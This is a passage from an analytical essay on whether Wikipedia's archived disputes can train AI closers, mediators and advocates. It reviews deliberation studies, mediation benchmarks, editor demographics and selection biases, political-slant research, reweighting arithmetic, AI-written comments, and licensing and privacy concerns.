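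This is a modest win over people who weren't professional mediators, and neither they nor the AI could revise their statements after critiques. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The trials also tested whether the process left people less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. This score rose by about eight points after AI mediation. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, and their groups became no more united.

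Unlike exposure to other opinions, mediation made opinions converge, though this may not have required an AI. Opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that much of the effect came from the procedure.

Participants reported no change in their views in about 60 per cent of rounds. In a separate online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, but did not move at all on Brexit.

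The participants discussed national policy in an experiment, and no law depended on their answers. Tessler and colleagues (2026) ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. Someone who understood the system could misstate their opinion to move the group statement closer to what they want. The reward model may also predict preferences less accurately for people who don't write in standard English, which would in effect miscount their votes.

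The experiments also used groups of no more than five. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, then combining the results in two more stages. This would let people check each stage, but a minority view could disappear at any of them. If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of the three stages, it would reach the final statement 73 per cent of the time.

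### Whether summaries represent minorities

A closer has to summarise opinions but doesn't have to change them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise opinions. For the part about minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's.

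Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained on ratings from 3,600 people scored how well the summary represented each opinion. Every model's summaries represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The larger gap is equivalent to roughly two-thirds of a point on the human raters' five-point scale.

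The researchers also used a program to pick out opinions with unusual content. These scored lower too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, while randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. Fewer than one in ten of the opinions in either minority group were in both. For example, someone who wrote that tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race had an unusual argument but didn't feel like part of a minority.

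These gaps are evidence that AI summaries can treat minorities unfairly, but the judge is imperfect. Its scores correlated with individual people's ratings at only about 0.48, though the general-purpose models did far worse.

Some gap may also be appropriate. If 900 people give one reason and 100 give another, a proportionate summary will spend less space on the second, and the 100 may feel less well represented. Wikipedia's principle of due weight permits this. But a closer who leaves out the second reason altogether has made a mistake, and an average score doesn't distinguish between omitting a reason and giving it less space.

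### Mediation between simulated people

Testing mediators on real people is expensive, so some researchers use simulated people instead. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,661 dialogues between simulated speakers from different countries. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played both speakers, and the researchers instructed it to start a conflict at a random point. In one dialogue, speakers from Cyprus and Singapore argue about what makes a good neighbour.

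Six models had to pick the moment when a mediator should step in. Their accuracy ranged from 11 to 36 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. Five of the six usually chose too early a moment. Asking them to reason first made five of the six less accurate. These were older models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

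Fine-tuning on the dialogues raised three small models to between 92 and 98 per cent, so purpose-made data can teach a model to find the conflict in this kind of dialogue. The right answer was always the turn where the script introduced the conflict, whereas real arguments often build up over several comments, and people may disagree about when a mediator would have been welcome.

The benchmark's definition of success is a bigger problem. The benchmark places each comment on a six-stage scale that runs from failing to notice cultural differences, through accepting them as equally valid, to combining several cultural perspectives. Mediation counts as successful if the speaker moves up the scale. But someone can understand another culture's rules about marriage and still think them unjust. The scale could count that person as less advanced than someone who accepts the rules, which would mean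 taking a side in a dispute about values. Lee and colleagues warn against using it to suppress legitimate disagreement, and acknowledge that a speaker may sound accepting only to avoid conflict.

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) used 737 hostile Reddit threads on subjects from religion to football. Twelve models wrote messages meant to calm the arguments, and another model scored the messages against principles written for each thread. Every model's average score was between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters got 8.03 and GPT-5 got 8.21, so the scores give little indication of which would make the better mediator.

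The researchers then had a model simulate the users' replies. They report fewer toxic words and exclamation marks after mediation, but hardly any change in how much the simulated users disagreed. No real Reddit user saw the messages. Simulated users may also be too easy to calm, since models playing Wikipedia editors wrote too few harsh comments and models playing people in a logic puzzle agreed too often.

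A developer could train a model on Wikipedia's talk-page comments to play the parties to a dispute, then use it to test mediators. Many people in the archive don't give in quickly, even when the messages they get are polite. But the model would probably also learn to quote Wikipedia's rules, which would make it unrealistic in an argument about religion or football outside Wikipedia.

### Agents that argue for people

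A model could also be a party to a dispute on a real person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and can join discussions while the user is away. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank them. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

The researchers measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each discussion were. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unattended agents began their opinions with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

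Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views. Still, an agent that replaces its user's opinion with a typical AI answer has failed as a party to the dispute, even if it argues politely. The archive can't correct this, because it has no private statements of editors' beliefs to compare with what they wrote. Training a model to make fair concessions wouldn't help either if the user never wanted to concede the point.

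### How Wikipedia's editors treat AI help

Wikipedia's editors have become wary of AI in their own discussions. In a December 2024 request for comment, they decided that administrators and closers may "discount, strike, or collapse" comments obviously written by AI, according to Wikipedia's list of its discussions about AI. The talk page guideline now lets editors strike or collapse such comments (*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*).

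Some descriptions of the rules are stricter. Wiki Education, which runs programmes for new editors, says in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that Wikipedia prohibits generative AI in talk-page discussions. Wikipedia's page on large language models is milder, and strongly discourages using AI to write comments "in a non-transparent way". An editor who discloses help from a model is therefore in a better position than one who hides it, but a closer could still discount the comment.

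Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that editors adopted a stricter rule for articles in March 2026, which says they can't contain AI-generated text. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. An AI mediator's most useful contribution might be a new sentence that both sides accept, but an editor would have to write it.

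There are practical reasons for the caution. Jimmy Wales proposed using ChatGPT to give people feedback on draft articles, but in his test it misidentified policies and suggested sources that didn't exist. Editors rejected the idea, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal*.

Editors' reactions also depend on who uses the AI. In the interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia*, experienced editors said that others usually accepted their AI-assisted edits, and one received warm praise for copyediting that ChatGPT had done. Newcomers said others quickly spotted and rejected theirs. Experienced editors knew the site's rules well enough to fix or discard the AI's bad suggestions. One of them was still furious about being wrongly accused of using AI, and another had seen people attack an article simply because AI had helped write it.

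These 16 people had all chosen to use AI, so they aren't typical editors, and they were talking about edits to articles rather than discussions. But if editors react similarly in discussions, a model would be more welcome as a private assistant to an experienced closer than as a participant.

Wikum, a tool for closers that Amy Zhang and colleagues developed, could include such an assistant. To summarise a long discussion, users tag and group comments, summarise small threads, and then combine those summaries until they cover the whole discussion. Several people can share the work. WikiConference North America's *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia* (2019) reports that early studies with eight frequent closers suggested Wikum helps with large requests for comment.

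A model could draft the small summaries, and the closer could check each one against the handful of comments it covers. That is much easier than checking one summary of 200 comments, and the closer still makes the decision. This use also barely depends on the fifth premise, because the model would still be working on Wikipedia.

### Disputes without a shared rulebook

Skills learned from the archive may transfer to other settings because many of them don't depend on Wikipedia's rules. Good closers separate what people disagree about from what they both accept, and describe each view in a way its supporters would recognise. Editors' practice of attributing a claim instead of asserting it works almost anywhere. Models can also apply related skills to new subjects. Google's model trained for neutrality did about as well on new topics as on familiar ones, although it was trained on newly written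 answers rather than disputes.

People don't need shared rules to accept a common text. The Habermas Machine's participants had nothing like Wikipedia's policies, but they endorsed many of the statements the machine wrote. Tessler and colleagues point out that common ground can include a clear account of what the group still disagrees about. As Sunstein argued, people may also support the same result for different reasons.

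The objection is that Wikipedia's disputes end largely because of its rules. A closer can discount an argument because editors are supposed to accept the policies behind that decision. In a family dispute over a relative's new name, a model that discounted one sibling's religious argument would be siding with the other. The siblings also haven't agreed to accept any equivalent of a "no consensus" outcome.

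A developer could tell a model to follow Wikipedia's neutrality rule in such a conversation, but the rule was made for describing published views. A mediator normally has to listen properly to both siblings, even if hardly anyone has written about the view one of them holds.

The siblings also have a relationship to protect. Editors who fall out can work on different articles, but the siblings will probably meet at the next family gathering. Tessler and colleagues note that resolving a conflict may depend on trust and empathy, which their procedure does little to build because the participants never meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic deliberation.

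School boards, neighbourhood associations and political parties often have to agree on a text, and they usually have some rules for adopting one. A model that had learned from Wikipedia to find acceptable wording could plausibly help them. It would be less useful to parents who have to choose a school, because agreeing on a text would not settle their dispute.

For these reasons, the fifth premise is fairly plausible for closers and weak for mediators. For parties, the archive can supply realistic arguments, but it can't show whether a model faithfully represents the person it speaks for.

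Some methods that work on Wikipedia would be a mistake elsewhere. Editors can't settle what to call someone by phoning them, because articles have to rest on published sources, but the obvious first step for the brother and sister is to ask their relative.

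## Whose disagreements the records hold

The brother and sister can ask their relative because they know who is missing from the conversation. It is harder for a developer who trains a model on Wikipedia's disputes to find out who is missing. The sixth premise was that the people in the records are an acceptable sample, and whether they are depends on what the model is meant to learn. A model that only has to learn how opponents answer each other needs both sides in the archive, but not in any particular proportion. If it also learns from the outcomes which wordings are fair, the proportions matter much more, because they influenced the outcomes.

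### Four filters

To influence a recorded outcome, a person has to edit Wikipedia, join the dispute, and stay on the site when things go badly. A closer then has to give their argument some weight.

Small disadvantages at each filter multiply into a large one. Suppose two groups each make up half of the public, and members of the first are 70 per cent as likely as members of the second to get through each of the four filters. For every 100 arguments from the second group that end up counting, about 24 from the first will count (0.7⁴ × 100). The first group's share is then 24/124, or about 19 per cent, even though no single filter looks very unfair.

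### Who edits

Most people who register never become regular editors. According to Wikipedia's article on its own community, about 633,000 of its 129 million accounts were active in April 2026, which is fewer than one in 200.

The latest published figures on editors' gender come from the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights* survey of March and April 2024. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of editors worldwide were men, 14 per cent were women and 5 per cent were gender diverse (people could choose more than one category). In the previous survey, 80 per cent were men and 13 per cent were women, according to Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia’s U.S. editors* (2023).

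| Group | Share of editors | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Women, worldwide | 14% | About 50% |
| Women, United States | 16–18% | About 50% |
| Black or African American people, United States | 3% | 14.2% |
| Hispanic or Latino people, United States | 3.2% | 19.5% |
| White people, United States | 80.3% | 71% |

The figures on country and education are older. Wikipedia's page on editor demographics still relies on a 2011 survey, in which 20 per cent of editors lived in the United States, 12 per cent in Germany and 7 per cent in Russia. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, had 3 per cent of the editors and was the only country outside Europe and North America in the top ten. In 2018, 85 per cent of contributors had some education beyond secondary school, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018). The foundation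 sent out its next survey on 16 April 2026, but its project page, *Community Insights 2026*, lists no results yet.

Surveys like these miss people who don't answer them. Researchers have tried better sampling and corrections, and their estimates of the gender gap vary. But none of that work overturned the finding that most editors are men, according to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia.

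These numbers are only indirect evidence about values, since two women with the same background can disagree completely about abortion. Still, some disputes are about things that happen mostly to people in groups with few editors, and those people will often be absent from the discussion.

### Who joins a dispute

The surveys cover editors in general, but dispute records come from the few who join a particular dispute. Most requests for comment are small enough for a handful of enthusiasts to dominate. No published survey appears to show how the people who join disputes differ from other editors.

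Some of the selection is deliberate. The Arbitration Committee limits editing on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict to accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits. This keeps out vandals and throwaway accounts, but also Israelis and Palestinians who came to Wikipedia because of the war and don't want to make 500 edits on other subjects first.

Outside groups have also tried to put their own people into these disputes. In 2008 The Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian organisation, published leaked emails that appeared to come from a campaign by CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog. Under the plan, supporters would edit unrelated subjects until they became administrators, then use their powers to help pro-Israel editors. At least five editors received lifetime bans. In 2024 Jewish Insider reported that members of the coalition Tech for Palestine had used the chat service Discord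 to choose articles and request changes. By its estimate, which it called conservative, the group was responsible for 260 edits to 114 articles.

In January 2025 the Arbitration Committee barred eight editors from the topic of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict for their conduct. Press reports described six as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli. There may have been more active editors on the pro-Palestinian side, or more complaints about them, so these counts don't show which side's editors were more likely to break the rules.

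The main danger for a dataset is that coordinated comments look independent. Ten people who met in a chat group and agreed on an argument may provide little more information than one. Closers should discount their comments, but can do so only if they know about the chat group.

Innocent coordination causes problems as well. Johnson and Lescak point out in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* that editors of some language editions plan their work on Facebook or Telegram, which affects any conversation data that researchers extract from the site. A talk page may then show quick agreement because the editors argued somewhere else.

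### What gets challenged

The people who start disputes decide what others have to defend. In *Ms. Categorized*, Tripodi (2021) combined interviews and observation with data on deletion nominations. She found that, among biographies of people who met Wikipedia's criteria for inclusion, editors nominated those of women for deletion more often than those of men.

Outcome labels would hide any unfairness in which biographies editors nominate for deletion. If editors nominate many good biographies of women and then keep them, a dataset will show a long run of "keep" decisions, which looks like favourable treatment. Any unfairness lies in how often someone had to spend a week defending an article that nobody should have challenged. A model trained on the outcomes would have no data on the biographies of men that nobody challenged.

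Tripodi's result does not prove that nominators were biased against women. New articles may attract more nominations for deletion than old ones, and campaigns to write about women have produced many new articles. A fair comparison would match biographies by the article's age and the quality of its sources.

Wikipedia's coverage of women has also changed. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study of 5,825 biology professors at major American research universities. Until 2018 the women were less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography, but by 2024 they were 25 per cent more likely. Editors affiliated with Women in Red, a volunteer project, had created 78 of the 163 women's biographies written since 2015. The women with biographies also had fewer publications and citations than the men with biographies, so men in this field may now need a stronger research record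 to get one.

Biographies of biology professors are a tiny part of the encyclopedia, and only about a fifth of biographies in the English edition are of women. But the change shows that an organised group can shift Wikipedia's coverage within a decade, and that a model trained on older deletion debates may learn a pattern that has since weakened or reversed.

### Who stays

*Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) offers an explanation of how English Wikipedia became more reliable. In its early years, editors disagreed about what neutrality required for fringe subjects such as pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. One camp wanted to treat fringe claims with respect, and the other wanted to state plainly in articles that experts reject them. The rules were vague enough to support either reading.

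The second camp won some early disputes. Its opponents became discouraged and left, or administrators banned them, which made the next dispute easier to win. Over time the stricter reading of the rules became normal, partly because fewer people remained to argue against it.

Losing a dispute can drive people away whether or not they were wrong. Most readers will be glad that it drove away supporters of fake cancer cures, but in a normative dispute the losers may have had a reasonable case. Their departure also makes the archived outcomes look more certain than they should. Suppose editors narrowly settle a moral question in 2008, half of the losing side quits, and the next twenty discussions all end the same way. A dataset would contain twenty-one outcomes for the same position, but the last twenty would be partly consequences of the first.

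In an extreme case, a group of editors controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020, according to *The Case of Croatian Wikipedia* (2021), an outside expert's assessment commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation. The group used administrators' powers against critics and slanted articles towards Croatian nationalism, including articles on the country's fascist government in the Second World War. An outcome label would record the group's victories as consensus. Anyone training a model on that edition would need to know its history, because the discussions could look orderly once the critics had gone.

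### Whose arguments closers credit

There is much less evidence about the last filter. An editor who knows the site's rules well has an advantage over one who has an equally good point but can't connect it to a policy. This helps experienced editors, and probably people who write fluent English and are used to formal argument.

Closers would be unfair in a different way if they gave the same argument more credit when a well-known editor made it. This could explain why requests for comment with experienced participants are more likely to get a result, but experienced editors may also argue better or know which disputes to avoid.

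An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give closers copies of the same discussion and randomly change which arguments appear under a veteran's name and which under a newcomer's. If the closers' decisions followed the names, that would show that the outcomes partly reflect the editors' status. The experiment would need consenting closers and copied discussions, since tampering with real ones would break the site's rules.

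### Other languages, other archives

English Wikipedia is one of more than 300 language editions, each with its own editors. In late 2017, the English and Hebrew articles described Jerusalem as Israel's capital, while the Arabic article described it as a city in occupied Palestine that Israel claimed as its capital. In 2021, editors of the Hebrew edition replaced "occupation" with "rule" in the title of its article on the Israeli occupation of the West Bank.

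Johnson and Lescak trace such differences to where editors live, the sources they can get, and each community's rules and habits. The English, French and Arabic editions have editors from many countries. The Croatian and Japanese editions are much more tied to a single country, which makes it harder to find an editor who sees a national controversy from outside. Johnson and colleagues count 126 editions with a formal page on the neutrality rule, and communities can interpret and enforce even that rule differently.

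A developer could use these differences by training or testing a model on the same dispute in several languages. Someone who read only the English discussion of Jerusalem might miss an objection that seems obvious to editors of the Arabic edition. But adding languages won't produce a fair sample of humanity. Pew Research Center notes that the Mandarin and Hindi editions rank low in page views given how many people speak those languages, and that mainland China blocks the site. Smaller editions also have far fewer disputes to learn from.

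### Politically mixed teams

The best evidence in the archive's favour comes from Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019). In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, they analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much the editor contributed to conservative and liberal articles, and checked the estimates against surveys of editors.

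Articles edited by a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives had higher quality ratings than articles whose editors mostly leaned one way. The difference was clearest for political articles. The mixed teams also had longer debates on the talk pages, stuck more closely to the substance and made more use of Wikipedia's policies.

Wikipedia's editors don't need to mirror the public for opponents to do good work together, as long as both sides take part. For a developer who wants examples of constructive disagreement, this suggests choosing disputes with a real mix of views and leaving out those with only one side.

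The study can't show that the mix of editors caused the articles' quality, because important subjects may attract both more varied editors and more careful work. An article rated highly on Wikipedia's own scale may still seem unfair to people outside Wikipedia. Balance between American liberals and conservatives does little for a dispute from which, for example, Indian Muslims are missing.

### Claims of political slant

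Critics on the American right often say that left-wing editors control Wikipedia. After the community banned Sanger for canvassing in 2026, the New York Post's editorial board went further and wrote that "fanatic editors – possibly state-sponsored" had taken over, as quoted in The Signpost. The ban is very weak evidence of a takeover. Advocates on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict also accuse the site of favouring their opponents, though complaints from both sides don't prove that it is neutral.

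A 2023 survey asked Wikipedia users in eight languages to place themselves on a left-right political scale. Bayer (2024), in *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users*, found that the answers leaned left of centre overall, with a sizeable group at the far-right end. The survey covered readers as well as contributors, and Bayer did not adjust the answers for who had responded, so they are weak evidence of the political views of the dozen people in a typical request for comment.

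Other studies look at the articles. In a 2024 study for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado found that articles associated right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment than left-of-centre ones. Johnson and colleagues describe earlier research which found that slant in articles on American politics declined steadily over English Wikipedia's first ten years.

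*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* is the most detailed recent comparison. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie collected 1,394 pairs of articles on politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They described each politician's ideology using experts' ratings of the politician's party. Four AI judges rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

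The models rated 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7 per cent of Wikipedia's. Both encyclopedias were more often too kind than too harsh, but to different people:

| Politician's party | Effect on Wikipedia's rating | Effect on Grokipedia's rating |
|---|---|---|
| More right-wing on economics | Not statistically significant | +0.221 |
| More supportive of LGBT equality | +0.077 | −0.095 |
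| More open to immigration | +0.036 | Not statistically significant |

Each number is the change in the rating when the party's score on that measure rises by one standard deviation. By these numbers, Wikipedia favours socially liberal politicians, as its critics claim, but only slightly. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched as a more neutral alternative, has a stronger slant towards the economic right.

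The judges are the study's main weakness. Claude called only 25 per cent of all articles neutral, while DeepSeek called 86.9 per cent neutral, and the researchers did not check the ratings against people's. Other studies have found that most leading models lean somewhat left. If the judges share a slant with Wikipedia, they may rate articles with that slant as neutral, which would make Wikipedia look better and Grokipedia worse. Even Grok, which writes Grokipedia, rated it more biased than Wikipedia, but the evidence on Grok's own politics is mixed. The judges' instructions also defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does. This probably mattered less, because 86 per cent of ratings stayed exactly the same when the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs.

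None of these studies measures slant in the disputes. An article may favour a politician because the newspapers do, because no critics edited it, or because closers sided with the politician's admirers. Only the last would directly distort outcome labels. A researcher could test for it by matching proposals that favour the left with proposals that favour the right, where both have similar sources and support, and checking whether closers adopted them equally often.

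### What reweighting can repair

A developer who knows that one group wrote too few comments can give its comments more weight in training. Suppose groups A and B are equally large in the population, but A wrote 80 of the 100 comments in a dataset and B wrote 20. To make each group count for half, the developer gives each of A's comments a weight of 50/80 = 0.625 and each of B's a weight of 50/20 = 2.5.

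This can change the result. If 48 of A's comments and 4 of B's support a proposal, the raw share in favour is 52 per cent. The weighted share is

(48 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5)/100 = (30 + 10)/100 = 40 per cent.

The balance has a price, because half of the result now depends on only 20 comments. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, which is the number of equally weighted comments that would give an equally precise estimate. With weights *w*, it is

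(Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² = 100²/(80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000/156.25 = 64.

The 100 weighted comments therefore carry as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. This assumes that comments are independent, which they rarely are in a dispute. If every editor wrote five comments and never changed position, the dataset would contain only 20 editors' opinions, and the effective number would fall to 64/5, or about 13.

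Weighting can't represent a group that wrote nothing, because there are no comments to weight. It can also mislead when the few people who did write are unusual for their group. If most of group B quit after losing early disputes, the 20 comments may come from the members who minded losing least. A weight of 2.5 would then amplify the views of the people in B who most resemble A.

Reweighting also faces two practical obstacles. The first is that a developer usually doesn't know who belongs to which group. The foundation does not publish the individual answers to its editor surveys, partly because someone could combine them with editors' public histories to identify who gave them. The second is that reweighting the comments doesn't change the outcome label. In the example, a closer who saw 52 comments for the proposal and 48 against might have adopted it, and a developer can't learn from reweighting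 what the closer would have done if both groups had turned up in equal numbers.

### AI-written text in the archive

Newer records may also contain text that was generated by a language model and reflects no person's views. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of language models on Wikipedia articles at about 1 per cent in certain categories.

The influence can be far larger where a community welcomes the technology. Korean Wikipedia has an AI tool called WikiVault, which editors use almost entirely to translate articles from English. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, found that only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but they used it to create 11.1 per cent of the new articles and add 27.0 per cent of all new text. Nearly 80 per cent of these editors had made more than 1,000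 edits before trying it.

WikiVault brought over English Wikipedia's editorial choices along with its facts. One administrator said English articles could call an athlete "one of the world's best" if sources did, but thought this violated neutrality as the Korean edition understood it. The same person had noticed more editors treating English Wikipedia's style as the correct one. Others worried that their encyclopedia would come to mirror the English one, and organised an event to write about local subjects. In February 2026, after a backlog of unreviewed translations, the community limited how many times a day each person could use the tool.

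If translations carry one language edition's judgements into another, a developer who compares the two to find differences in values may mistake copied judgements for independent agreement.

All of this evidence is about articles. Song and colleagues' list of where editors used WikiVault includes articles, templates, categories and personal drafts, but no talk pages. Huang and colleagues' 1 per cent doesn't measure discussions either. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many comments in Wikipedia's disputes come from AI.

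Even a small share of AI-written comments may cause trouble. Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025) observes that Wikipedia depends heavily on trust between humans and that language models put pressure on that trust. An editor who asks a chatbot for the best policy argument may get a polished case that they only partly believe, and several editors who ask the same chatbot may seem to have reached the same view independently. Closers on English Wikipedia can discount comments obviously written by AI, so the AI-written comments that affect outcomes will tend to be the ones nobody noticed.

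A developer could avoid the problem in training by using only discussions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though this would leave out later disputes. The same cutoff won't work for the forecasting test described earlier, because that test needs recent disputes, which are the most likely to contain AI-written arguments.

### Licences, privacy and consent

Wikipedia publishes its revision histories under open licences, which editors accept whenever they save a comment. Anyone may copy and adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit its authors and release adaptations on the same terms. It is less clear how these conditions apply to a model trained on the text. A company can easily credit the source of a dataset, but a chatbot's answer can't sensibly list the thousands of editors whose arguments influenced it.

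Research ethics rules place few restrictions on using dispute records. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), a study of how editors identify AI-written text, explains that Wikipedia's guidance does not require researchers to recruit editors as subjects for offline analysis of public data. Its researchers replaced usernames with scrambled codes but quoted editors word for word. This is reasonable when studying wording, but anyone can paste a quotation into a search engine and probably find who wrote it. A dataset of dispute records has the same problem throughout because it consists of editors' comments.

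Public information can also become more dangerous when someone gathers it in one place. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of Wikipedia's administrators, warns that making their public logs easier to collect at scale could put them at risk. The researchers excluded editions with very few active administrators from their interviews because readers might recognise individuals from their answers. Labelling talk pages creates a similar risk. One page might show that an editor was rude once, but a dataset that marks every personal attack could be used to profile the editor's behaviour over ten years. A similar profile of political arguments could endanger someone who edits articles about an authoritarian government.

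*Life Histories of Taboo Knowledge Artifacts* (2024) hid account names, although an ethics board had decided that the study was not research on human subjects. Its two researchers knew they were taking people's actions out of their original context and might reveal patterns those people would find uncomfortable.

Editors agreed to let others reuse their words, but not necessarily to help build a machine that mediates family arguments or argues politics with voters, and most wrote their comments before such a thing seemed possible. Some would be delighted and others appalled. A developer could at least announce the project on Wikipedia, let editors withdraw their comments, and remove unneeded names and conduct labels. Projects like Wikibench go further, because the editors know from the start that they are making data. Testing an AI mediator on live disputes would require much more than an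 open licence, since under Wikipedia's rules the site is not a laboratory.

### Compared with what?

A defender of the archive can fairly reply that every source of human feedback is selective, including the people who train commercial chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The 19 who answered a survey about themselves were much better balanced by gender than Wikipedia's editors, but about nine in ten had a degree. Wikipedia's tens of thousands of volunteers, who come from many countries, compare fairly well with a group of 40 contractors.

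*Citizens' panels*, which bring together people chosen partly by lottery to discuss a public question, come closer to a representative sample. The Habermas Machine's UK assembly of 200 people was one example. But typically only 2 to 5 per cent of those invited accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Organisers then choose among the volunteers so that the panel matches the public on traits such as age, gender and education. The panel can still differ from the public on traits that nobody measured, such as willingness to spend a weekend discussing politics.

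| Source | Who takes part | Can the developer find missing groups? | What they provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia disputes | Volunteers who care about the subject | Not for past disputes | Weeks of argument between real opponents |
| Paid annotators | People the company hires | Yes, by hiring them | Quick judgements on questions the company chooses |
| Citizens' panels | Volunteers from a random invitation | Partly, through quotas | Considered opinions after hearing from others |

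Selection alone doesn't disqualify Wikipedia, but it can't be corrected in past disputes. A company with no rural annotators can hire some, and a panel's organisers can invite more people, but nobody can add women to a 2013 request for comment. Wikipedia's selection also depends partly on who won earlier disputes, because an editor who keeps losing may leave. An annotator who disagrees with everyone else will usually still get paid, unless the company treats disagreement as bad work.

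One advantage of the archive is that its participants care about the disputes. An annotator who spends two minutes comparing two sentences about a far-right party has nothing at stake, whereas editors who argued over the same sentence for a month thought it mattered and had to answer people who disagreed with them.

The sixth premise is therefore reasonably sound if the aim is to learn how committed people argue, particularly in disputes where both sides had capable defenders. But it is weak if a developer wants to use the outcomes as evidence of which values a model should favour, because too many people had no part in deciding them.

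The sources also work better together than alone. A developer could learn possible compromises from the archive, then ask people outside it what they think of them. In the invented dispute, the developer could show the attributed sentence to 200 of the party's voters and 200 of the people it campaigns against. That would be enough for a rough answer, and neither group would have to learn Wikipedia's rules first.
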